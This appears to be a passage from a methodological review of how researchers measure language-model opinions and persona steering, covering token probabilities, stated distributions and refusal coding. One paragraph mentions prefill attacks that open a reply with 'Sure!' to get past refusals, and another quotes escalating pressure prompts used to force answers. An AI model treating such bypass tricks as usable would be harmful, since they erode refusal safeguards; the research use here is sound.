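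The best evidence for the first-token method comes from steered models. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, used persona prompts to simulate people from 59 countries, described by attributes such as age and income. Before each World Values Survey question, the model saw three examples of "What is 1+1?" answered with a single letter. For four open models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they compared the first-token distribution with 100 sampled replies. Similarity, measured as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged 0.980, and no model averaged below 0.960.

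This is consistent with the high mismatch rates. If a model replies with only one letter, the first token is the whole answer, and sampling it 100 times should reproduce the first-token probabilities, apart from random error. The test shows that the examples made the models follow the format, but not whether the models would express the same opinions in ordinary sentences. Jian and colleagues limit their conclusion to questions with fixed options.

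### When the interface hides some options

Researchers can read every token's probability in a model they run themselves, but companies' interfaces return only some of these probabilities or none. *MORABLES* (2025), a multiple-choice test about the morals of fables, obtained probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and these tokens consistently included the option labels. It reports that token probabilities were unavailable for Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) did obtain the top 20 from Gemini 2.0 Flash, so access may depend on the interface or the date.

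Even the available probabilities may vary between runs of the same query. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) had ChatGPT grade research papers and repeated the same query several times. The probability of the second-highest grade was 90 percent in one run and 82 percent in another.

If an option is missing from the top 20 tokens, the researcher has to estimate its probability. Jian and colleagues divide the probability outside the top 20 equally among the missing options, but cap each share at the probability of the least likely option that appeared. Suppose the probabilities of the top 20 tokens add up to 0.99, and the list includes A at 0.004 but not B, C or D. Each missing option gets a third of the remaining 0.01, or about 0.0033. After rescaling, A has 29 percent and the others have 24 percent each.

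The even spread comes almost entirely from the estimate, though it makes the model look as if it has almost no preference. It can also make the model look well aligned, as even spreads often do. If no option appears, the rule assigns all options equal shares. The format examples should make such cases rare, but they could be common if another study applied the same rule to a talkative model.

### What the repairs assume

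*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) describes several repairs and tests them on persona-prompted models. In its comparison, however, methods based on token probabilities often did worse than having the model write an option.

**Summing token variants.** A model can start the same answer in several ways, so researchers add up the probabilities of all the tokens that encode it. For a question about the 2016 US election, "Don", "donald" and "Tru" would all count toward Donald Trump. This assumes that the list is complete and that each token has only one meaning, but "Don" could also be the start of "Don't know". Summing also doesn't help if the reply opens with a word like "Sure", which doesn't identify a candidate.

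**Restricting the vocabulary** means blocking every token that doesn't belong to an option. This solves the problem of options missing from the top 20. It doesn't bring the first-token reading closer to the written answer, because blocking the other tokens and rescaling gives the same distribution, $F$, as dividing each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. The researcher still has to assume that the rare replies that open with a letter represent the rest.

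To prefill an answer, the researcher inserts words such as "My answer is" at the start of the model's reply and reads the next token. The model continues as if it had written those words, so an answer letter becomes a natural next token. In tests by Cappelletti and colleagues, prefilling raised average accuracy across 14 benchmarks by between 1.8 points (Ministral 8B) and 25.9 points (Gemma 2 9B). But it lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy on a test of moral decisions from 77.5 to 64.3 percent.

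Researchers who prefill a reply assume that the prefix changes only its form. This assumption is doubtful for opinions, because Cappelletti and colleagues adapted the technique from attacks that use an opening like "Sure!" to get past a model's refusals. An answer instead of a refusal may be useful to a researcher who wants to simulate survey respondents, but in a study of what the model says to its users, that answer is an artifact of the format.

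Jian and colleagues use three arithmetic questions as examples of the format, which makes a single-letter reply more likely. The model could copy the letter instead of the format, as seems to have happened with "Answer: C", so the examples have different correct letters to reduce this risk.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they reply, so the first token they generate isn't part of the answer. Ahnert and colleagues read the first token after the model finishes reasoning. *Do Stop Me Now*, which detects refusals and other stock replies instead of opinions, inserts an empty reasoning phase and reads the token that follows.

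These methods measure different things. As *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) sets out, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is an average over all the reasoning texts $z$ that the model might write:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z)$$

The empty reasoning phase skips the average over reasoning texts and gives the model's probabilities without reasoning. Reading the token after one reasoning text gives a single term of that average, $P(y\mid x,z)$. Suppose 60 percent of a model's reasoning texts end in favour of "agree" and 40 percent in favour of "disagree". After any one of them, the model may be almost certain of its answer, so a single reading would show close to 100 percent for one side. Recovering the 60/40 split takes many reasoning texts. Generating them takes nearly all the computation needed to collect written answers, so the first-token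 method no longer saves much.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models consistently assign higher probabilities to answer tokens than to reasoning tokens. It attributes this to the model having already reached a conclusion. The pattern fits the example, though the paper didn't study opinions or steering.

Skipping the reasoning may also change the opinion a model gives. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* found that short categorical answers underestimate alignment compared with answers that follow written reasoning. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* steered models to answer as individual respondents and found no significant difference in accuracy with and without reasoning, but the models' answers after reasoning clustered on particular options, most strongly in Llama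 4.

### When token probabilities are the right measure

For base models, token probabilities are often the better choice. *Look at the Text* notes that base models follow instructions so poorly that their text can be impossible to interpret as an answer. A letter is also a natural continuation after a list of options and "Answer:". The first token seems to carry more information in base models. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, a base model reached the correct answer 70 percent of the time from its most likely first token and 55 percent from its twentieth most likely. Researchers still have to vary the order and letters of the options because of label bias.

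Token probabilities can also work for a chat model that reliably replies with a letter, and they require far fewer replies than sampling written answers. Jian and colleagues simulated 2,420 groups on 160 questions, which took 387,200 prompts per model and setting. Sampling 100 written answers to each prompt would have taken almost 39 million replies. The team first checked the method on a few models, which is a reasonable compromise if the written answers in the check use the format the researcher cares about.

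A steering study needs this check both with and without the persona, because the persona may change how often the model starts its answer with a letter. Suppose the letters hold 20 percent of the probability before steering and 95 percent after it. By the formula above, the steered reading is within 0.05 of the written answers, but the unsteered one could be off by up to 0.80. Much of the apparent steering effect could then come from error in the unsteered reading. Wang and colleagues tested OpinionQA only without personas, and Jian and colleagues made their comparison only with them, so neither study shows how often this happens.

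## Do stated distributions match the answers a model gives?

Token probabilities and written answers both come from a model answering the question. A researcher can instead ask the model to state how a group's answers would be distributed, which is called a verbalized distribution, as Liu and colleagues did for their GPT-5 scores. But a model may state one distribution for a group and give quite different answers when told to answer as that group.

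### A coin with known odds

Meister and colleagues compared token probabilities and verbalized distributions with a third method, the sequence. The model writes 30 simulated answers in a row, such as "ABBBAABD...", and the researcher counts the letters.

The first test of all three methods used a biased coin. The prompt gave the odds and asked the model to simulate a flip, so a model told that heads comes up 70 percent of the time should give "H" a probability of 0.7. The token probabilities were far from the odds in the prompt, while the sequences and the stated percentages were much closer.

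Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o without a persona. They asked it 200 times to choose between two options with odds of 70 to 30, and it chose the first option every time. When they swapped the odds, it switched to the other option, so it was using the instruction. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it wrote 70 and 30 percent.

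Raising the temperature can't fix this in practice. On some of the test distributions, the log-odds between the model's top two options exceeded 14. A 70/30 split has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Temperature divides the log-odds, so reducing them from 14 to 0.85 requires a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

### The same comparison on survey questions

Meister and colleagues then steered five models, all since superseded, toward political parties, sexes, racial groups and countries. They used 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA and the 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which countries differed most. They also built a dataset, NYT Book Opinions, by having 346 people rate how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. Some prompts contained only a persona, while others also included the group's real answer distributions on five similar questions,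 a method called few-shot steering.

The table gives the total variation distance from the human answers, averaged over the datasets, groups and both steering methods.

| Model | Token probabilities | After temperature scaling | Sequence of 30 | Verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
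| Anthropic Haiku | – | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| Anthropic Opus | – | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

A uniform guess, which gives every option an equal share and uses no information about the group, scores 0.363. GPT-4's token probabilities were much worse than this guess, while its stated percentages were clearly better. The method also reverses the ranking of the three models that have both scores. GPT-4 ranks last on token probabilities and first on stated percentages, and GPT-3.5 does the opposite.

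Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A $\tau$ above 1 flattens the distribution without changing its top answer. Since this halved GPT-4's distance, much of its error came from overconfidence rather than from favouring the wrong option. But Meister and colleagues chose $\tau$ using the human answers, so 0.273 is a best case. The Llama figure is odd, because a high enough temperature makes almost any distribution uniform and should bring the distance down to about 0.363. The reason may be that some options had a recorded probability of zero, which no temperature can raise.

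Adding real answer distributions to the persona prompt improved the sequences of every model except GPT-3.5. With only a persona, the models produced stereotypes. For example, simulated Democrats had a 13 percent chance of being "very unlikely" to read a book, compared with 33 percent of Democrats in the survey.

Meister and colleagues also asked people to estimate the percentages for OpinionQA and the book questions. People's estimates had an average distance of 0.250 from the actual percentages, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's. Doing better than people isn't very reassuring, since people are poor at guessing the views of the opposing party and their guesses couldn't replace a poll.

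### The knowledge-to-simulation gap

Meister and colleagues call the difference between stating a distribution and sampling from it the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*. They define it as the percentage by which the error grows when the model writes a sequence instead of percentages:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{TV}_{\text{sequence}}}{\text{TV}_{\text{verbalized}}}-1$$

The gap is about 21 percent for GPT-4 (0.278/0.229 − 1) and ranges from 9 percent for GPT-3.5 to 44 percent for Opus. GPT-3.5 also has the least accurate stated percentages, so a small gap doesn't mean that a model simulates well.

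Part of the gap may be sampling noise. Even 30 random draws from the human distribution itself would differ from it by 0.115 on average. Suppose a model states equal shares for four options, with an error of 0.229, and then draws 30 independent answers from those shares. I estimate roughly that noise would add only about 0.01 to the error if every option is off by the same amount, and about 0.06 if two options are exactly right and the other two contain all the error. GPT-4's two scores differ by 0.049, so noise could explain much of its gap. Noise is a less likely explanation for Opus, whose scores differ by 0.099.

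Later studies found large differences without relying on 30-answer sequences. *SimBench* (2025) asks models to estimate percentages for "your group", and stated percentages were more accurate than token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model it tested. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 OpinionQA questions as each of 100 personas, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The combined answers were 0.46 from the Pew results, while the percentages GPT-4o gave when asked once for the population's distribution, with no persona, were within 0.22. Drawing the personas from the actual respondents didn't help (0.48), so the choice of personas didn't cause the larger error.

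They also repeated some of the questions 50 times. In 57 percent of the persona-question pairs, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. A persona made of six demographic facts describes many people who disagree with each other, so its answers should vary more than one person's would.

Newer models still tend to underestimate how varied human responses are. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, on predicting people's behavior from information such as their demographics or earlier choices, and found this tendency in the general-purpose models. The tasks were mostly economic games and personality questions, so the result may not apply equally to opinion polls.

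### When the top answers differ

Meister and colleagues measured how far each distribution was from the human answers. *Speak vs. Know*, a later paper by the three researchers who wrote Liu and colleagues' study, also compares the two distributions with each other. It calls the token probabilities the model's behavior and the stated percentages its knowledge. The table shows three models steered with persona prompts toward the 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey.

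| Model | Alignment: token probabilities | Alignment: verbalized | Top-answer accuracy: token probabilities | Top-answer accuracy: verbalized | Same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.765 | 0.875 | 0.799 | 0.809 | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.804 | 0.865 | 0.813 | 0.791 | 62.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.779 | 0.843 | 0.748 | 0.765 | 60.5% |

The verbalized distributions have much higher alignment scores, but they are hardly better at identifying a country's most common answer, as scored by an accuracy measure that gives partial credit for nearby options. On about 37 percent of questions, the option with the highest stated percentage isn't the one with the highest token probability. On those questions, a researcher who reports only the stated percentages would report a top answer that the model doesn't choose when it has to pick one.

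The alignment advantage comes mainly from the shape of the distributions. The paper measures shape with normalized entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when every option has an equal share. Across six persona-prompted models and the three datasets Meister and colleagues used, entropy averaged 0.32 for token probabilities, 0.85 for stated percentages and 0.75 for the human answers. The stated distributions are flatter than the human ones, but much closer to them in shape than the token probabilities are.

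"Behavior" here means only how the model answers when the prompt requires a single letter, because the token probabilities were measured in that format.

### Why a flat distribution scores well

For the group in the first section whose answers split 10/20/40/30, a uniform guess scored 0.867, while a model that always gave the most common answer scored 0.767. A model that stated 25/30/25/20 for this group would score 0.833, still well above 0.767, even though it has the wrong top answer and puts too much weight on the low end of the scale.

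Here is the same comparison with a second group that mostly agrees.

| Model's distribution | Divided group (10/20/40/30) | Mostly agreeing group (70/20/7/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.867 | 0.643 |
| Always the group's most common answer | 0.767 | 0.857 |
| 25/30/25/20 | 0.833 | 0.677 |

A model that has no information about either group and always guesses an even split would therefore seem much better aligned with the divided one. *Speak vs. Know* found what looks like a real case. Without steering, OLMo's stated percentages aligned better with Mongolia than with any other country except the United States, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues had found a similarly high score for Mongolia with an unsteered DeepSeek-R1, and suggested that the model might have learned about the country indirectly through regional media. The simpler explanation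 is that Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly, so a uniform guess scores 0.863 for Mongolia, compared with 0.800 for the United States and 0.750 for Myanmar.

To take this into account, we can calculate how much of the distance between a uniform guess and a perfect score each model covers:

$$\frac{A_{\text{model}}-A_{\text{uniform}}}{1-A_{\text{uniform}}}$$

| Country | OLMo 3.1: alignment | OLMo 3.1: distance covered | Qwen2.5: alignment | Qwen2.5: distance covered |
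|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 46% | 0.905 | 53% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 18% | 0.879 | 12% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 7% | 0.783 | 13% |

Mongolia and the United States have nearly the same raw score in OLMo, but the model improves on a uniform guess far more for the United States. In Qwen2.5, Mongolia even falls slightly behind Myanmar. Mongolia's high alignment score is therefore weak evidence that the models know something about the country, though these comparisons don't prove that they know nothing.

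### Mixing the two distributions

*Speak vs. Know* proposes a weighted average of the token probabilities $D_{\text{token}}$ and the stated percentages $D_{\text{stated}}$:

$$D=w\,D_{\text{token}}+(1-w)\,D_{\text{stated}}$$

The mixture is meant to keep the shape of the stated distribution while giving it the same top answer as the token probabilities. Suppose a model states 40/35/15/10 for options A to D, but its token probabilities are 21/65/10/4. With a weight of $w=0.2$ on the token probabilities, the mixture is roughly 36/41/14/9. The top answer moves from A to B, and the rest of the distribution barely changes.

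The method fits one weight for each model and dataset by minimising the distance from the stated percentages plus a penalty. The penalty applies whenever another option overtakes the one with the highest token probability, so a larger penalty makes the token probabilities count for more. The researchers chose the penalty's size for each model by maximising the share of matching top answers minus the total variation distance from the human answers.

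Averaged over six persona-prompted models and three datasets, mixing raised the share of matching top answers from 71.6 to 95.6 percent. It also raised the distance from the human answers from 0.288 to 0.338. *Speak vs. Know* describes this as a slight increase, but a uniform guess scored 0.363 in Meister and colleagues' version of the same datasets. If that figure applies here, the stated percentages were only 0.075 closer to the human answers than a uniform guess before mixing, and mixing removed about two thirds of that advantage.

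The method also produces part of the improvement in matching by design, because it adds token probabilities and then checks whether the result agrees with them. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a matching top answer matters. The researchers weighted one percentage point of matching and one point of distance equally, but other uses could justify a different weighting.

Applying the mixture to the unsteered country scores moved Mongolia from second to tenth place in OLMo. Adding a concentrated distribution tends to lower the score of any country with evenly spread answers, so the fall alone doesn't show that the new ranking is better. The scores were therefore compared with the models' accuracy on questions about everyday life in 11 countries. The mixture's scores tracked this accuracy better than the verbalized scores in 10 of 12 comparisons. This gives the mixture some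 support, although token probabilities alone did best in four comparisons.

### Does a stated distribution measure steering?

Meister and colleagues concluded that token probabilities underestimate how well models can represent groups. *Speak vs. Know* argues instead that stated percentages may show what a model knows about a group but not how it behaves when steered. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which studies travel destinations, similarly treats a single choice as the model's best guess and the stated percentages as its beliefs.

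The wording of the prompts supports this distinction. In *Speak vs. Know*, the token-probability prompt tells the model to simulate an answer from the group, while the other prompt asks for the distribution of the group's answers. A model can do the second task without taking on the persona, just as a pollster can estimate how Republicans will vote without being a Republican.

The unsteered baseline changes too. Even without a persona, the prompt for stated percentages includes an instruction to rely on an understanding of "how humans may respond", so the model estimates the opinions of people in general rather than giving its own. A steering gain measured this way is the difference between two estimates. The same may be true of the gains for China and Germany that Liu and colleagues reported for GPT-5, since they modelled their prompts on Meister and colleagues' design.

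*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested the two tasks separately, using 59 Pew questions about economics. It compared base models with versions that had received post-training, which turns them into assistants. In one task, the models answered as members of the public in their own words, and a second language model, the *model judge*, assigned each reply to an option. In the other, the models stated percentages. The table shows total variation distances averaged over six demographic groups and one condition without a group.

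| Model | Stated: base | Stated: post-trained | Answers: base | Answers: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

A uniform guess scores 0.271. The post-trained models' answers scored much worse than that, even though two of those three models stated percentages that scored clearly better. The base models' answers were close to the uniform guess, and the smaller Olmo base model did better by answering than by stating percentages. So language models can avoid a large gap between the percentages they state and the answers they give. The gap seems to grow during post-training, which fits Jang and colleagues' finding that an unsteered OLMo 2 model got worse at sampling from simple distributions after each stage.

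Post-training also increased the differences between groups. These were about 70 percent as large as in the human data for base models, but about twice as large as in the human data for post-trained models. A study using post-trained models could therefore overstate how much two groups disagree while understating the disagreement within each group.

More training can reduce the gap. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model to vary its answers in the proportions given in the prompt. On new GlobalOpinionQA prompts and a simple task about drawing coloured balls, training removed 80 to 92 percent of the error beyond sampling noise. When the prompts named the country or described the balls but left out the percentages, it still removed 56 to 69 percent. The model could therefore use some of what it knew about the countries when answering, but only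 after training. Before training, its stated percentages would have described its answers poorly.

### Which distribution to use

For a researcher who only needs to estimate a group's percentages, asking the model to state them is usually the best choice. The researcher should compare the stated percentages with a uniform guess for the same group and, where possible, with real answers. Jang and colleagues found that stated percentages beat persona answers even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate (0.34 against 0.49). But nobody can confirm in advance that this will hold for a population without survey data.

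To simulate individual respondents, Meister and colleagues suggest using an outside sampler to draw answers from the stated distribution. This fixes the lack of variety in answers to a single question. But if the sampler draws the answer to each question separately, it loses the correlations between answers to different questions within each group.

Researchers have to collect a model's answers to describe what users will see or to test whether steering changed those answers. Suppose a persona raises the stated share for "agree" from 50 to 70 percent, but the model picks "agree" every time with or without the persona. The stated percentages show a 20-point steering effect, but users see no change. If the stated share instead moves only from 45 to 55 percent while the model's answer flips from always "disagree" to always "agree", the stated percentages greatly understate a change that every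 user would notice.

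## What do forced choice and refusals change?

Chat models often don't take a side on political questions, although most of the comparisons so far have assumed that they do. A *refusal* is a reply that takes none of the substantive positions, whether the model declines outright, hedges or goes off topic. Researchers can try to prevent refusals with a *forced choice*, a format that requires the model to pick one of the listed options and gives it no way to decline. Otherwise they have to decide how to count the refusals. Both forcing a choice and the method of counting refusals can hide a steering effect or make one appear where there is none.

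### The Political Compass experiments

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents rate each statement on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Ten of the studies used prompts meant to force the model to choose an answer. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and only three did any robustness testing beyond repeating the same prompts.

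The team then tested ten chat models, all now historical, without steering them. The first prompt listed the four options but didn't tell the model to pick one. Four other prompts added increasing pressure:

- Answer only with the label.
- You have to pick one of the four options.
- You have to pick one or I will lose my job.
- You have to pick one or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die.

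A valid answer was one that picked a single option.

| Models | Valid answers without forcing | Valid answers with forcing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two versions | None | Few or none with any prompt |
| GPT-3.5, two versions | None, and 1 of 62 | At least 80.6% |
| Llama 2, three sizes | 6.5% to 45.2% | More with plain instructions, but few once the prompt mentioned a lost job |
| Zephyr 7B | None | Most with the mildest prompt |
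| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Most with the mildest prompt |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% with every prompt |

Wording that forced one model to choose an answer could have the opposite effect on another, and none of the wordings worked on GPT-4. A study that reports only forced answers may therefore leave out the models that are hard to force into choosing.

Two of the researchers also read 100 of the invalid replies from the unforced test. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion. But 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 refused to answer at all. At least 17 replies therefore disclaimed any opinion and still argued for one side.

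For the next test, Röttger and colleagues kept the forced choice and reworded the opening question in ten ways, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". They used Mistral 7B v0.1 and the newer GPT-3.5, which had given the most valid answers. Both models stayed in the libertarian left quarter of the chart but moved within it. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. For both models, the scores from the two most distant wordings were farther apart than those of Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. GPT-3.5's answers contradicted each other across wordings on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's did on 14.

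In the last test, the same two models wrote longer texts, such as a blog post about each statement. GPT-4 coded the texts as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and matched human labels on at least 99 percent of a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in its texts, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

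The blog-post prompts still asked for a clear stance, so this test shows the effect of removing the answer options, not of removing the pressure to choose. Röttger and colleagues found that most changes were toward the economic right and the libertarian side. But every reversal was from agreeing to disagreeing, so its political direction depended on the statement's wording. A general tendency to agree in multiple choice, or to disagree in blog posts, could produce the same pattern without any change in political views.

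### Do newer models behave the same way?

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) later repeated parts of this design, giving the multiple-choice version of the test to persona-prompted models. In all seven models with more than a billion parameters, the language, the wording of the instructions, the order of the options and the wording of the persona each had a statistically significant effect on both axes. Larger models also separated the personas more clearly, so steering can have a visible effect in this format even though the exact coordinates are unstable.

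Refusals are still common when nothing forces an answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six current systems in scripted conversations. In the condition without a user identity, the conversation opened with "So should abortion be legal?" Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 4 31B refused to take a position every time, and Grok 4.3 refused 98 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 refused only 2 percent of the time. This contrasts sharply with the results for older GPT models, although those came from the Political Compass Test rather than an open question about abortion.

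The simulated user then pressed twice for a direct answer, much as a forcing prompt would. In conversations about Catalan independence where the user had revealed a political identity, DeepSeek took a position in 19 percent of its first answers, 95 percent after one push, and 97 percent after two. Gemma never took a position. The effect of pressure still varies as widely between models as it did in 2024.

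### What counts as a refusal?

Studies that report a "refusal rate" may be counting different things.

| Reply | Example | Usual coding |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | "I can't give an opinion on this." | Missing, or a separate outcome |
| Hedge | "Supporters say one thing, critics another." | Missing, a refusal, or the midpoint of the scale |
| Middle position | "I think both sides have a point." | The midpoint, or invalid if the test has no middle |
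| Neutral option | The model picks "neither agree nor disagree". | The midpoint |
| Unparseable output | The model lists several options. | Discarded |

The hardest coding decision is telling a hedge from a middle position. Timoneda told the judges to look for whether the model presents the view as its own. A model that calls the issue balanced in its own view has taken a position, while one that only reports what each side thinks has refused. Röttger and colleagues needed agreement or disagreement to score the Political Compass Test, so both replies would have fallen into their "neither" category. A reply that one study scores as 5 out of 10 can therefore be missing data in another.

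Partial refusals are easy to miss. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which compares models' answers to paired prompts about international conflicts, counts them separately from full refusals. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B fully refused at similar rates (21.1 and 22.2 percent), but Qwen partly refused another 21.2 percent of the time, while GPT-OSS never did. *Poli-Bias* also recomputes its bias score using only the pairs in which neither answer refuses or rejects the premise of the question.

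Models often give unparseable answers because they fail to follow the format, so a single "invalid" category mixes these failures with refusals. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026), unsteered models rated descriptions of people on a numbered scale. Base models gave many more invalid answers than instruction-tuned ones, often because they ignored the format or listed several options. A few of the instruction-tuned models' invalid answers were refusals, for instance to make a hiring decision.

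The coding can change which model looks most biased. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* used BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes rather than steering. For free-text answers, a model judge coded every expression of uncertainty as "unknown", which is one of the test's regular answers. On questions without enough information to answer, Mistral 7B had the highest bias score in multiple choice (16.4 percent) but the lowest in free text (1.4 percent). The judge sometimes coded answers as "unknown" when it shouldn't have, so some of the drop may come from the coding. For OpinionQA, the same study kept explicit refusals as a separate category.

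### How the coding changes a steering effect

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question 100 times. Without steering, it agrees 30 times, disagrees 10 times and refuses 60 times. With steering, it agrees 60 times, disagrees 20 times and refuses 20 times.

| How to count refusals | Unsteered agreement | Steered agreement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 75% | 75% | None |
| Score them as midpoints | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
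| Keep them in the total, but not as agreement | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Allow any hidden answer | 30–90% | 60–80% | −30 to +50 points |

The last row gives the range of results if every refusal hid an answer. Unsteered agreement would be 30 percent if all 60 refusals hid disagreement and 90 percent if all hid agreement. A forced choice replaces the refusals with answers, so it could show any effect from −30 to +50 points, even if it left the other answers unchanged.

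Let $r$ be the share of refusals and $p$ the share of agreement among the remaining answers. Dropping refusals gives $p$. Scoring each refusal as half an agreement gives

$$\frac{1}{2}+(1-r)\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Midpoint coding therefore multiplies the model's lean, its distance from an even split, by the share of questions it answers. Here the lean among the answers is 25 points both times, but the share answered rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The measured lean rises from 10 to 20 points only because the model refuses less often.

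The change in refusals still matters, because a user of the steered model is twice as likely to get an answer, and twice as likely to get one that agrees. If refusal counts as a third answer, the total variation distance between the two conditions is 0.40. Someone describing the model would say that steering had a large effect, though it didn't change the balance of opinion among the answers. If someone instead used the model to simulate a group that splits 75/25, dropping the refusals would give a perfect alignment score in both conditions, even though the unsteered model usually gave no usable answer.

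We can narrow the possible range if we also assume that steering never turns an answer into a refusal. Half of the 80 steered answers then come from runs that would have produced an answer without steering. Those 40 answers could include all 20 disagreements, for 50 percent agreement, or none of them, for 100 percent. Agreement without steering was 75 percent, so the effect on these runs is between −25 and +25 percentage points. The economist David Lee developed this method, known as Lee bounds, for studies in which some outcomes are missing.

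### Scoring engagement apart from stance

Timoneda ran into this problem in an audit of 7,500 conversations in which the user first reveals a political identity, such as strongly conservative or strongly liberal, and then asks for the assistant's view. The audit measures how far the assistant's answers follow the user's stated politics. Unlike in persona prompting, nobody tells the assistant to answer as someone else.

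Two model judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first decided whether each answer took a position. They agreed 93.9 percent of the time, and the main analysis leaves out the answers on which they disagreed. If an answer took a position or presented one as the obvious default, the judges scored it from 0 to 10. Both judges were also among the systems in the audit, so Timoneda recalculated the results with each judge alone and found that the main findings held.

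A check against human coding suggests that the refusals weren't entirely neutral. Of 700 answers from a pilot study about abortion, the judges excluded 555, nearly all as refusals. The human coder had scored 347 of the excluded answers at 5, the midpoint, and the other 208 slightly on the side of legal abortion.

Each slope below is the number of points an answer moves toward the user's side per step along the identity scale. The third column multiplies the slope among real answers by the share answered. The result is roughly the slope that midpoint coding would give if refusals were unrelated to the user's identity.

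| System and topic | Share answered | Slope among answers | Slope × share answered | Slope with refusals scored as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, abortion | 92% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, abortion | 25% | 1.53 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.3, abortion | 17% | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, abortion | 20% | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, abortion | 9% | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
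| Gemma 4 31B, climate change | 81% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4.3, Catalan independence | 33% | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

In four of the five abortion rows, coding refusals as the midpoint, 5, mainly shrinks the slope in proportion to the share of refusals. DeepSeek's answers shift the most when refusals are excluded, but they shift less than GPT-5.5's when refusals are coded as 5.

Gemma's slope more than triples instead. When it answered, Gemma nearly always endorsed the scientific consensus on climate change, but it often refused to answer skeptics. Scoring those refusals as 5 makes it seem to move toward the skeptics' view. Grok's slope on Catalan independence barely changes, but this is a coincidence. When it answered, Grok opposed independence whoever asked, and it answered opponents far more often than strong supporters. Scoring its refusals as 5 therefore creates a slope, which is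 close to the one among its answers.

A slope can also miss unequal treatment. Claude took a position on abortion in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and at most 5 percent of its answers to anyone else. Scoring refusals as 5 gives a slope of 0.02, which makes it look as if Claude treats everyone the same.

Systems that refuse often have wide ranges of possible slopes. If each refusal is replaced with whichever extreme value changes the slope most, DeepSeek's abortion slope could be anywhere from −2.04 to 2.76, while GPT-5.5's stays between 0.32 and 1.08. Under the more informative Lee bounds, DeepSeek's answers to strongly liberal and strongly conservative users differ by 7.8 to 8.4 points. For Claude, the difference is between −0.4 and 4.6 points, so its few answers don't establish that it adapts its position to the user.

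### When refusals decide which models get studied

Refusals can also remove whole models from a study. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used model responses collected during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The prompts gave no persona and asked what percentage of voters would call each candidate favorable, call them unfavorable, or skip the question. Predicting that 7 percent of voters would skip was a valid answer, whereas declining to predict anything was a refusal.

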